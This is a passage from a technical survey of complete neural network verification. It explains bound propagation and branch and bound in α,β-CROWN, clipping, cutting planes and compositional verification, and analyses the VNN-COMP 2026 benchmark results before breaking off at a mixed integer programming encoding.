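The upper line is fixed, but the slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line is furthest from the curve at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1 the gap is 0.5, and for l = −0.01 and u = 1 it is just under 0.01. A neuron whose input range barely crosses zero still counts as unstable, but it loosens the bounds only slightly.

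The same network shows why the free slopes matter. A lower bound on y is

y ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x

With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, this gives only y ≥ −1, but with equal slopes it gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so α,β-CROWN can improve the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any step.

### When the lines are not enough

An example from Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, needs a split. The inputs are x₁, between −1 and 2, and x₂, between −2 and 1, and the network computes

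z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6

z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7

f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

Zhou and colleagues ask whether f ≥ 0 and follow only one of the resulting cases. That property is false because f = −1 at the input (2, 1), so this section uses the true property f ≥ −2 instead.

Here z₁ ranges from −2 to 22 and z₂ from −13 to 5, so both neurons are unstable. Interval bounds give f ≥ −5. For a linear bound, the verifier works backwards from the output. The first neuron enters f with a plus sign, so it gets its lower line, which is z₁ itself if the slope is 1. The second enters with a minus sign, so it gets its upper line. Substituting the definitions of z₁ and z₂ then gives a bound in terms of the inputs:

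f ≥ z₁ − 5(z₂ + 13)/18 = (−7x₁ − 121x₂ + 78)/18

The right-hand side has a minimum of about −3.17 at (2, 1). That is better than −5 but still below −2, and no other slope improves it.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the same substitution at every layer. The lines for each unstable neuron depend on its bounds l and u, so the verifier has to bound the early layers before the later ones. The method also works for any other activation function that lines can enclose.

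We now split on the second neuron. If it is active, f is at least z₁ − z₂ = −4x₁ − 6x₂ + 13, which is never below −1. If it is inactive, f equals ReLU(z₁), which is never negative. Both cases satisfy the property, which completes the proof.

Splitting on the first neuron is a worse choice. If z₁ ≥ 0, the bound stays at −3.17 and the verifier has to split again. If z₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, but the upper line for the second still only gives f ≥ −5. The verifier has not yet used the fact that z₁ ≤ 0, which excludes most of the inputs. It can do so by adding a multiple of z₁:

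f ≥ −5(z₂ + 13)/18 + βz₁, for any β ≥ 0

This is valid because βz₁ is never positive in this case. The best choice, β = 25/18, raises the bound from −5 to −2.78, which is again not quite enough. A bad first split therefore leads to four cases instead of the two needed with a good one.

These multipliers are the β in the tool's name. Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every case, which is slow and hard to run on a graphics processor. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) replaced the linear programs with optimised multipliers and reported a speed-up of up to three orders of magnitude. The computation is then mostly matrix multiplication. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the library underneath α,β-CROWN can process up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one batch.

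### Why unstable neurons drive the cost

Branch and bound on ReLU networks is complete because the verifier can give an exact answer for any case in which every unstable neuron has a fixed state. But a network with U unstable neurons can have up to 2^U such cases.

Zhou and colleagues mention a network with 6,244 hidden neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Even 800 unstable neurons allow about 10^241 combinations of active and inactive states. A verifier can finish only because a good bound settles many combinations at once. If U neurons are unstable, a case settled after d splits covers 2^(U−d) combinations.

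Stable neurons require only one pass of ordinary arithmetic, so parameter count is a poor predictor of difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every instance of Duong and colleagues' hard photograph benchmark, which included networks with up to 58 million parameters, over 4,000 times as many as an aircraft network has.

When verifiers split the input ranges instead, as they usually do for the aircraft networks, neurons become stable as the boxes shrink.

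### Counting the subproblems

In the example, splitting on the first neuron left the case z₁ ≤ 0 open at −2.78 because the verifier still used the old range for z₂, from −13 to 5. Tools usually keep these old ranges because a search can have millions of subproblems and recomputing the ranges from scratch is slow. According to Zhou and colleagues, it takes about 10 seconds per subproblem in a network like the one with 6,244 neurons.

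Clip-and-Verify, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, uses the split to shrink the input box. In the example, z₁ ≤ 0 means x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is at most 1, and since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ is at least 5/7. In this smaller box z₂ is below −2.7, so the second neuron is inactive too. Then f = 0, which settles the case without another split. In the larger network, updating the old linear bounds for a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

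The method can also discard inputs for which an earlier bound proved the property. In the example, the first linear bound proves f ≥ −2 wherever 7x₁ + 121x₂ ≤ 114. This region covers about 94% of the original box and needs no further work. The remaining inputs all have x₂ above 0.82.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Complete clipping also tightens the range of each selected neuron directly, again with a multiplier β for each constraint. With n inputs and a single constraint, the best multiplier is either 0 or among at most n easily computed values, so the algorithm only has to sort them. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which may miss the best bound but always gives a valid one. A round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi at similar accuracy.

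The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the proven instances on three competition benchmarks that use input splitting. The first and third contain networks for stable control and for computer systems.

| Benchmark | Proven | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Relaxed and complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC (control) | 40 | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
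| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 138, or 139 with clipping | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 194 | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The 96% reduction in subproblems that the paper highlights comes from the first row, where the running time fell by only 27%. On nn4sys, full clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer, because each subproblem needed more work. Subproblem counts are therefore a poor substitute for running times, although papers often lead with them.

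Clipping made a larger difference on a very long search. For a network that controls a simulated drone, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours after 2.6 billion subproblems, and full clipping in 22 hours after 1.1 billion.

α,β-CROWN without clipping handled about 25,000 subproblems per second on ACAS Xu, while Reluplex made roughly four splits per second on its first aircraft property. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two tools split different things and ran on hardware from different decades. But it suggests that the newer tool's advantage comes from processing each case quickly rather than from needing few cases.

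### Cutting planes, or learned clauses as inequalities

Clipping uses the constraints of one case at a time. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but that some impossible behaviours allowed by the relaxation violate. In the example, the second neuron can be active only if the first one is. Let a₁ and a₂ be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. A SAT solver would store this fact as the clause a₁ ∨ ¬a₂. As an inequality, it is

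a₁ + (1 − a₂) ≥ 1

The relaxation lets a₁ and a₂ take fractional values, and the inequality still restricts them.

α,β-CROWN has two ways of using such cuts. GCP-CROWN adds general cuts, for example from a mixed integer programming solver, to the bound computation. BICCOS derives its own from cases that the search has already closed, much as a SAT solver learns from conflicts. The next table shows how many properties Zhou and colleagues could prove on four image benchmarks with cuts, with clipping and with both. The last column is their upper limit on the number that any tool could prove.

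| Benchmark | Neither | Cuts (BICCOS) | Clipping | Both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, residual networks | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Cuts alone help a lot on the first benchmark but only slightly on the others, and they take time. On the CIFAR-10 residual networks, the mean time per proven property rose from 9 to 17 seconds with cuts, and was 12 seconds with both. On another CIFAR-10 classifier, cuts raised the share of images proven robust from 42% to 48%, where the upper limit was 53%, and raised the mean time from 4 to 9 seconds.

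Even with both techniques, 37 CIFAR-100 properties that may well be true remain unresolved. The gains are useful but small, and they do not change the kind of network the tool can handle.

### What is left of SAT solving

α,β-CROWN never writes the network as clauses. It does keep the basic move of a SAT solver, which is to choose a true-or-false question and consider both answers. Propagation survives in another form, since tighter bounds after a split can force other neurons to be active or inactive. If the bounds show that the constraints contradict each other, the case closes, just as a conflict ends a branch in SAT search. Learned clauses survive only as optional cutting planes.

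α,β-CROWN keeps a long list of open cases and works on thousands of them at once, rather than following one line of guesses and backtracking. This suits a graphics processor, which is fast only when it can do the same arithmetic on many cases.

NeuralSAT keeps more of the SAT machinery, including clause learning and restarts. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), its developers extended an earlier version of the tool with restarts, parallel search and a check for neurons that become stable after a few guesses. They report that the extended tool, VeriStable, solved 12 times as many problems. Both versions learned clauses, so the result is not evidence for clause learning itself. It suggests that SAT-style verifiers gain most from adopting competing methods, since the stability check is closer to bound propagation than to SAT.

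### Training a network to be easy to verify

The methods so far take the network as given, but its developer can also train it to have fewer unstable neurons. The product l·u is negative exactly when a neuron is unstable, so a training objective can penalise negative products. Kai Xiao and colleagues added a term that rewards stability when they trained the real-valued image classifiers that Jia and Rinard later used for comparison.

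Their larger networks kept at least 97.5% accuracy on digits but reached only 43% to 61% on CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers exceed 90%. Training for stability explains at most part of that gap, because the networks were small and were also trained for robustness, which itself lowers accuracy.

The comparison is cleaner for the sparse binarised digit networks of Narodytska and colleagues, where rewarding stable signs gave a speed-up of three to six times and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It is uncertain how far this result carries over to real-valued networks on harder tasks.

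This kind of training does not affect completeness, because the verifier stays the same. Some related methods also replace the ReLU of a mostly stable neuron with a linear function. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* points out that the proof then covers the modified network, not the original. That is fine if the developer deploys the modified network.

### Verifying a network in parts

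Deep networks can exhaust a graphics processor's memory before the search gets anywhere. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, deal with this by cutting the network into consecutive parts. Their tool, CoVeNN, looks for a condition γ on the values that pass from one part to the next. It then needs two smaller proofs:

every allowed input makes the first part's output satisfy γ

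every value that satisfies γ makes the second part's output satisfy the property

The second proof assumes what the first one guarantees, which gives assume-guarantee reasoning its name.

The difficulty is finding γ. In the paper's example, two numbers pass between the parts. Bound propagation proves that they lie within ±5 and ±10, which is too loose for the second proof. An optimiser that searches for extreme outputs finds none beyond ±2 and ±4, but this doesn't prove that none exist. CoVeNN therefore tries to prove bounds in between, ±3 and ±5. The underlying verifier can't prove these, but the bounds it computes in the attempt establish ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough for the second proof. If they weren't, CoVeNN would try again, for up to four rounds.

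The evaluation ran CoVeNN with NeuralSAT and with α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, on one 24-gigabyte graphics processor with a limit of one hour per property. Each network had 20 robustness properties. The first three networks compress an image and reconstruct it, and the other four are residual networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Each pair of numbers gives the properties proven with NeuralSAT and with α,β-CROWN.

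| Network | Layers | Neurons | Parameters | Verifier alone | With CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 43,000 | 10,000 | 3 / 1 | 20 / 4 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 39,000 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 0 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 15,000 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 6 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 113,000 | 11 / 10 | 11 / 10 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 230,000 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 348,000 | 0 / 0 | 18 / 17 |
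| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 706,000 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 13 |

CoVeNN proved 95 of 140 properties when it used NeuralSAT and 59 when it used α,β-CROWN. On their own, NeuralSAT proved 14 and α,β-CROWN proved 11. A network with 110 layers and a million neurons is much too large for either verifier to fit into memory, though it has fewer parameters than many far shallower networks because a convolutional layer reuses the same weights across the image.

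Most of CoVeNN's gain comes from saving memory. On the smallest residual network, which fits in the processor's memory, it proved no more than the verifiers did alone. A processor with more memory would probably reduce its advantage. Several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations did not support one of the layer types in the reconstruction networks, which likely explains the weaker results with that tool on those networks.

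CoVeNN is sound but not complete. It answers only "proven" or "unknown" and never returns a counterexample. The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows why it can fail to prove a true property. If the network is cut after the hidden neurons, γ can only give a range for each neuron's output, which loses the connection between the outputs that a proof of y ≤ 1 needs. Both outputs reach 1, for different inputs, so no valid γ is tighter than 0 to 1 for each. The second part then gives y ≤ 2, and no number of further rounds will prove y ≤ 1.

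### Spreading the bounds over several processors

Vorobyov and Ilyushin also address the memory problem, but leave the network whole and divide the data between two GPUs. They adapt two methods used to train large models. Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the matrices of the linear bounds, so each GPU does part of the calculation. Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer's weights just before they are needed.

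| Network | What is divided | Peak memory on one processor | Peak memory on each of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 262,144 neurons | Weights and bounds | 26.8 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Eight layers of 4,096 neurons | Weights only | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |
| Digits, six layers of 256 neurons, with case splitting | Weights only | 1.54 GB | 1.54 GB |
| CIFAR-100 residual network | Weights only | 4.6 GB | 4.6 GB |

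Dividing both weights and bounds among the processors nearly halves the memory for the billion-weight network in the first row, the largest tested. But the method loses accuracy in deeper networks because it uses interval bounds for some hidden neurons to avoid constant communication between the processors. The final bounds were off by up to about 6 for a digit network with four layers and by almost 800 for one with six. Those bounds are still sound but far too loose to prove much.

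Dividing only the weights gives exactly the same bounds as using a single processor. It also works with branch and bound, so verification remains complete, but it saves no memory there, as the last two rows show. The optimised slopes take up most of the memory because the verifier stores separate slopes for every case in the batch. In the six-layer digit network, the weights take 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes.

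Vorobyov and Ilyushin report one property as fully proven, for the CIFAR-100 network, and its proof needed no case splitting. They measured memory but not running time, so there is no evidence yet that a second processor makes verification faster. The next step they name is dividing the slopes, which would allow larger networks or larger batches but leave the number of cases unchanged.

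## Model sizes, time limits and solve rates in the verification competition

The results described so far are hard to compare because the evaluations used different networks, machines and time limits. The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs every tool on the same instances under the same rules. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, which the organisers presented in Lisbon in July 2026.

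### Rules and scoring

Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost about the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, one has 32 cores and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, and one has 8 cores and an older graphics processor with 16 GB. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on the 32-core machine, and no team chose the 8-core one.

A benchmark is a set of related instances, and whoever proposes it sets the time limits. These may total at most six hours per benchmark, enough for six instances of one hour or 100 of 3.6 minutes. Two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded the cap, one of them with limits totalling 15 hours. α,β-CROWN's 22-hour run on the simulated drone controller would be far too long for this format.

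A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong verdict. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. Since 2025, tools have received no bonus for finishing faster within the time limit. On each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

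The teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six benchmarks with 245 instances. The table shows regular-track results for eight of the tools.

| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Solved | Proven | Refuted |
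|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,150 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 1,056 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | 1,001 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN won both tracks. The runner-up is more surprising. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It combines mostly known techniques, including bound propagation, integer programming and case splitting on a graphics processor, and solved 98% as many instances as the winner. This suggests that published methods, put together well, account for most of α,β-CROWN's lead over the rest of the field.

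None of the thirteen tools in the competition translates the network into clauses for a SAT solver. NeuralSAT, which learns clauses about neurons, comes closest to SAT-based verification. It solved 78% of the regular track, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN.

### Solve rates do not fall with size

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks, ordered by the size of their largest network. "Open" means the tool gave no accepted answer in time. Time limits marked "about" are averages over the benchmark.

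| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Allowed change | Time limit | Proven / refuted / open | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC (drone control) | 275 | 6 | A ring-shaped region of states | About 30 s | 68 / 12 / 0 | 100% |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | A box around a sentence's paraphrases | 20 s | 418 / 662 / 0 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | Mostly whole flight situations | 116 s | 139 / 47 / 0 | 100% |
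| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 on every colour value | 100 s | 123 / 0 / 77 | 61.5% |
| CORA (digits and photographs) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | A set of images around one image | About 30 s | 25 / 127 / 28 | 84.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | A shift of every colour value | 100 s | 139 / 38 / 23 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | A shift of every colour value | 100 s | 127 / 33 / 40 | 80.0% |
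| MetaRoom (indoor robots) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera moves of, for example, 0.01 mm | About 210 s | 93 / 6 / 1 | 99.0% |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | Ranges of queries or system states | About 110 s | 194 / 0 / 0 | 100% |
| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Small ranges of distance and noise | About 17 min | 8 / 12 / 1 | 95.2% |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | From one pixel to all of them | About 20 min | 18 / 0 / 0 | 100% |

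The largest model was fully solved, while the lowest solve rate was for networks with about 2,000 times fewer parameters. PyRAT's results are even harder to reconcile with the idea that size is the main obstacle. It proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but none of the 68 true properties of the drone controller, which has 275 parameters.

The drone properties cover large regions of the system's possible states, which can leave many neurons unstable. α,β-CROWN needed 142 million subproblems on this benchmark before its developers added clipping. A short time limit makes the benchmark even harder for slower tools.

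### Why VGG-16 was easier than a small transformer

VGG-16 is an image classifier that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, each represented by 150,528 numbers. Stanley Bak proposed the benchmark to test larger networks. He varied how many pixels may change, from one to the whole image. Ladner and colleagues give only this range, not the number for each of the 18 instances.

If only one pixel may change, three of the 150,528 inputs vary. Each first-layer neuron takes input from a 3 by 3 patch of pixels, so the changed pixel affects nine positions in each of the 64 filters, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The others stay constant. The affected area grows in later layers, but one pixel usually changes most of those values only slightly, so few neurons become unstable and the verification problem is much smaller than the network.

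The instances in which every pixel may change are a better test of scale, but the competition report does not state the radius, which limits how much each pixel may change. The radius was probably tiny, because all 18 properties were true and ordinary image classifiers are usually easy to fool when every pixel may change even slightly.

In the transformer benchmark, by contrast, all 3,072 colour values may shift at once. A transformer also multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input. These products stay nonlinear even after the case splitting that makes a ReLU network linear.

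The choice of images further lowered the solve rate, which would be higher than 61.5% on random test images. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, dropped the images on which an attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded. It also dropped those that simple bound propagation could prove robust.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 transformer properties as proven. This would be remarkable for a tool that solved a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances, and ACT gave ten wrong verdicts on other benchmarks. Because nearly all known counterexamples were removed, a false claim of robustness on this benchmark would rarely be detected. The result needs independent confirmation before anyone treats the verification of small vision transformers as a solved problem.

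### What the 94% consists of

SafeNLP supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 regular instances, almost a third. Its networks classify sentences and have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. A much larger language model, which the verifier does not check, first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers.

SafeNLP raises α,β-CROWN's overall solve rate only slightly in 2026. Without SafeNLP, the rate falls from 93.8% to 90.9%, and the unweighted average of α,β-CROWN's rates on the 24 benchmarks is 93.4%. SafeNLP had more weight in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues reported that α,β-CROWN had solved 2,575 instances on a track of 16 benchmarks. Up to 42% of those instances could have been SafeNLP sentences.

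The type of verdict matters more. Over a third of the instances α,β-CROWN solved in 2026 were counterexamples, and more than half of these came from SafeNLP. On the CORA benchmark, which includes classifiers trained both with and without robustness as a goal, it refuted 127 properties and proved 25, so the high solve rate, as with the traffic signs, is mostly due to fragile networks.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, is a useful baseline. It runs a standard attack, then bound propagation with optimised slopes, and never splits cases. It solved 46% of the regular track, including 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers and 147 of 180 on CORA, so these two benchmarks are now of little use for measuring progress in complete verification.

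SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Years of work on branch and bound have mostly improved verifiers' ability to find proofs rather than counterexamples.

Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left open, 77 are from the transformer benchmark, 40 from CIFAR-100, 28 from CORA, 23 from TinyImageNet and 22 from a new set of robustly trained classifiers. These five benchmarks account for 91% of the open instances, and all of them concern image classifiers with every pixel free to vary. About 18% of the CIFAR-100 properties have known counterexamples and the tool refuted 16.5%, so most of the 40 open CIFAR-100 properties are probably true.

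### A ceiling of 10 million parameters?

At least four of the competition's regular benchmarks contain networks with more than 10 million parameters: VGG-16, the image generators, the computer-systems networks, and a set called TLL, whose networks have up to 67 million. α,β-CROWN solved 264 of the 265 instances in these four benchmarks. The limit of around 10 million parameters sometimes given for formal verification is therefore wrong if taken literally.

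However, the size of each of these networks is misleading. The TLL networks have two inputs and mostly zero weights. The image generators have five inputs, and the computer-systems networks have at most 308. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a few pixels to change.

The figure is better read as a rough description of what people have tried. Apart from VGG-16, the largest image classifiers in the regular track have 7.4 million parameters. These come from MetaRoom, where the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the maximum is 3.8 million. Nobody has entered a classifier with, say, 50 million parameters and a radius of 1/255 on every pixel, so we can't tell from the competition whether verification would fail at that size.

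The CIFAR-100 networks were also easier to verify because their developers used bound propagation during training, which pushes a network towards weights that give tight bounds. An ordinarily trained network of the same size would probably be much harder to prove robust, and would have fewer true robustness properties to prove. A size limit is of little use to anyone deciding whether to verify a particular model unless it comes with the training method, the radius and the number of varying inputs.

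### Harder instances, friendlier networks

The new benchmark of robustly trained classifiers shows how strongly the choice of instances affects a solve rate. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The next table gives the share of images classified correctly, the share both classified correctly and proven robust, and the share that timed out.

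| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Proven robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

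α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the 60,000 properties. For the competition, Kaulen chose ten properties per network: two that had taken under 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. The same tool solved 63% of these 60 properties, with an average limit of six minutes. This rate is lower mostly because of how the properties were sampled.

The timeouts can also distort comparisons between networks. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network has 60.3% of images proven robust and the standard one has 66.0%. If every timed-out property were true, the wide network would lead with 74.6% against 72.6%. A verifier would have to settle more of the timed-out cases to show which network is more robust.

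The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks used a milder filter, which removed images that simple bound propagation could prove robust. The filter evidently worked, because SuperSimple proved no properties on either benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 on CIFAR-100 and 139 on TinyImageNet. Both tools would have had higher solve rates on a random sample of test images.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University make instances harder by rewriting the network. Their program, ReluSplitter, turns stable neurons into unstable ones without changing what the network computes. Suppose a neuron's incoming value z always lies between 0.5 and 2, so that the neuron simply outputs z. One could replace it using the identity

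z = ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1

Both new neurons are unstable, although the network's outputs don't change. The benchmark's 120 instances include both original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, while PyRAT solved 94 and Bright, another branch-and-bound tool, solved 82.

Other choices make the competition easier than practice. Because tool teams vote on the regular track, a model that most tools can't load has little chance of getting in. Teams with a tool in the 2026 competition had proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team helped propose seven. People who build verifiers tend to propose networks that a verifier might be able to handle, though there is no sign that the α,β-CROWN team picked easy ones, since its tool had its worst solve rate on the team's own transformer benchmark.

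Benchmark proposers often simplify the networks. The vision transformers have two or three layers and use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. The object detector in the YOLO benchmark has a much smaller core than the original and reads images of 52 by 52 pixels. For the database benchmark, the proposers replaced a tree of several networks with a single large one because tools could not handle switching between them.

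Teams can also tune their tools for each benchmark. The organisers want to reduce this tuning, and NeuralSAT's developers point out that their tool runs without it. Someone who uses a verifier on a new network would have to find good settings first, and may see lower solve rates than the published ones.

Because of these effects, the published solve rates for the filtered image benchmarks are probably lower than the rates for random test images would be. But published rates probably overestimate how often verification would succeed on a network that nobody designed, trained or simplified with verification in mind.

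### Progress since earlier years

ACAS Xu allows comparison over the longest period. In 2017 Reluplex needed 2.7 hours on average to prove the first aircraft property. In 2026 PyRAT proved it for all 45 networks in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each, excluding about 7.5 seconds of startup time. Newer hardware explains part of this speedup, but it is a factor of several thousand, so much of it must come from better algorithms.

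Progress is harder to see over a single year. α,β-CROWN's total rose from 2,575 to 3,164, mainly because the regular track grew. Seven benchmarks, including VGG-16 and the transformers, moved up from the extended track, and the robustly trained classifiers were new. The table below compares the two years on only the 16 benchmarks in the 2025 regular track, which had 2,709 instances in 2026.

| Tool | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
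|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 2,615 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 2,319 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 2,385 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 1,776 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 1,903 |

Both competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. If that is right, its decline came from changes to the instances and rules, not to the tool. According to the VNN-COMP website, proposers should generate instances from a random seed, so a new seed can change the exact questions, and a few benchmarks were revised. The organisers also checked counterexamples more strictly in 2026. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on SafeNLP, which wiped out its score there. Without them, it would have finished just ahead of PyRAT.

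α,β-CROWN's gain of 40 instances is too small to prove that it improved if unchanged software can solve 118 fewer instances from one year to the next. On the traffic-sign networks, it found 36 counterexamples, down from 43.

The gains by PyRAT and NNV are large enough to be real. PyRAT switched from the machine without a graphics processor to one with 24 GB of graphics memory, and proved 39 of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas in the SAT ReLU benchmark, up from nine the year before. NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, solved 73% more instances than in 2025. The weaker tools are improving faster than the best one, α,β-CROWN, at least on these older benchmarks, where it has fewer than 100 instances left to solve.

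### Whether one verifier is enough

A tool with a lower total may still solve instances that the winner cannot. Marginal contribution measures this by counting the instances that only this tool solves. If tool A solves 90 instances and tool B solves 50, of which A also solves 45, then B's marginal contribution is five. The Shapley value averages what a tool adds over every possible combination of the other tools.

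*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a study from Leiden University, used both measures and found that the top verifiers strongly complemented one another, with no single tool consistently dominating. The same was true of the 2022 competition results. In the category for fully connected networks, nnenum and PeregriNN were both competitive, but each solved many instances that the other did not.

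That finding still fits the tools ranked below the top two. On the 60 instances with robustly trained classifiers, NeuralSAT proved 16 properties and refuted four, while PyRAT proved six and refuted ten. The 16 properties NeuralSAT proved can't overlap with the ten PyRAT refuted, so together the tools solved at least 26 instances, compared with 20 for NeuralSAT alone and 16 for PyRAT alone.

The results at the top have changed since 2022. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved at least as many instances as any other tool on 22 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The exceptions were TinyImageNet, where Vibecheck solved one more instance, and the transformer benchmark, where a doubtful claim put ACT ahead. The benchmark totals do not show how much the tools' solved instances overlap, but all the other tools together could add at most the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left open, or 6% of the track. Running a second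 verifier after α,β-CROWN would therefore settle few additional properties, whereas running one after PyRAT or NeuralSAT could settle many more.

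## From single inputs to datasets, whole input spaces and control systems

α,β-CROWN settled over 90% of the competition's regular instances, but most of those concern a small region around one input. Anyone deploying a model also needs to know how it behaves on thousands of other inputs and, if it controls a machine, how that machine behaves over time.

### What a whole test set costs

At 100 seconds per image, a verifier needs 11.6 days on one machine to check a test set of 10,000 images. For the 50,000 validation images of the photograph collection ImageNet, it needs 58 days on one machine, or one day on 58 machines. The whole run must be repeated for each additional radius and after each retraining, because a proof holds only for the exact weights that the verifier analysed.

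Multiplying the time for a typical image by the number of images can greatly underestimate the time needed to verify a dataset. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports running times for a common splitting rule on a CIFAR-10 network, with a median of 3.9 seconds, a mean of 41 seconds and 5% of runs timing out. For 10,000 images, the total would be 11 hours based on the median but 4.7 days based on the mean.

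### Full test sets in 2017 and 2026

The first exact figures for real-valued networks on a full test set came from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Mixed integer programming adds whole-number variables to a linear program. Each unstable neuron, with an incoming value z between l and u, gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and its output y must satisfy

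y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These inequalities force y = z when a is 1 and y = 0 when a is 0. Stable neurons don't need such a variable.

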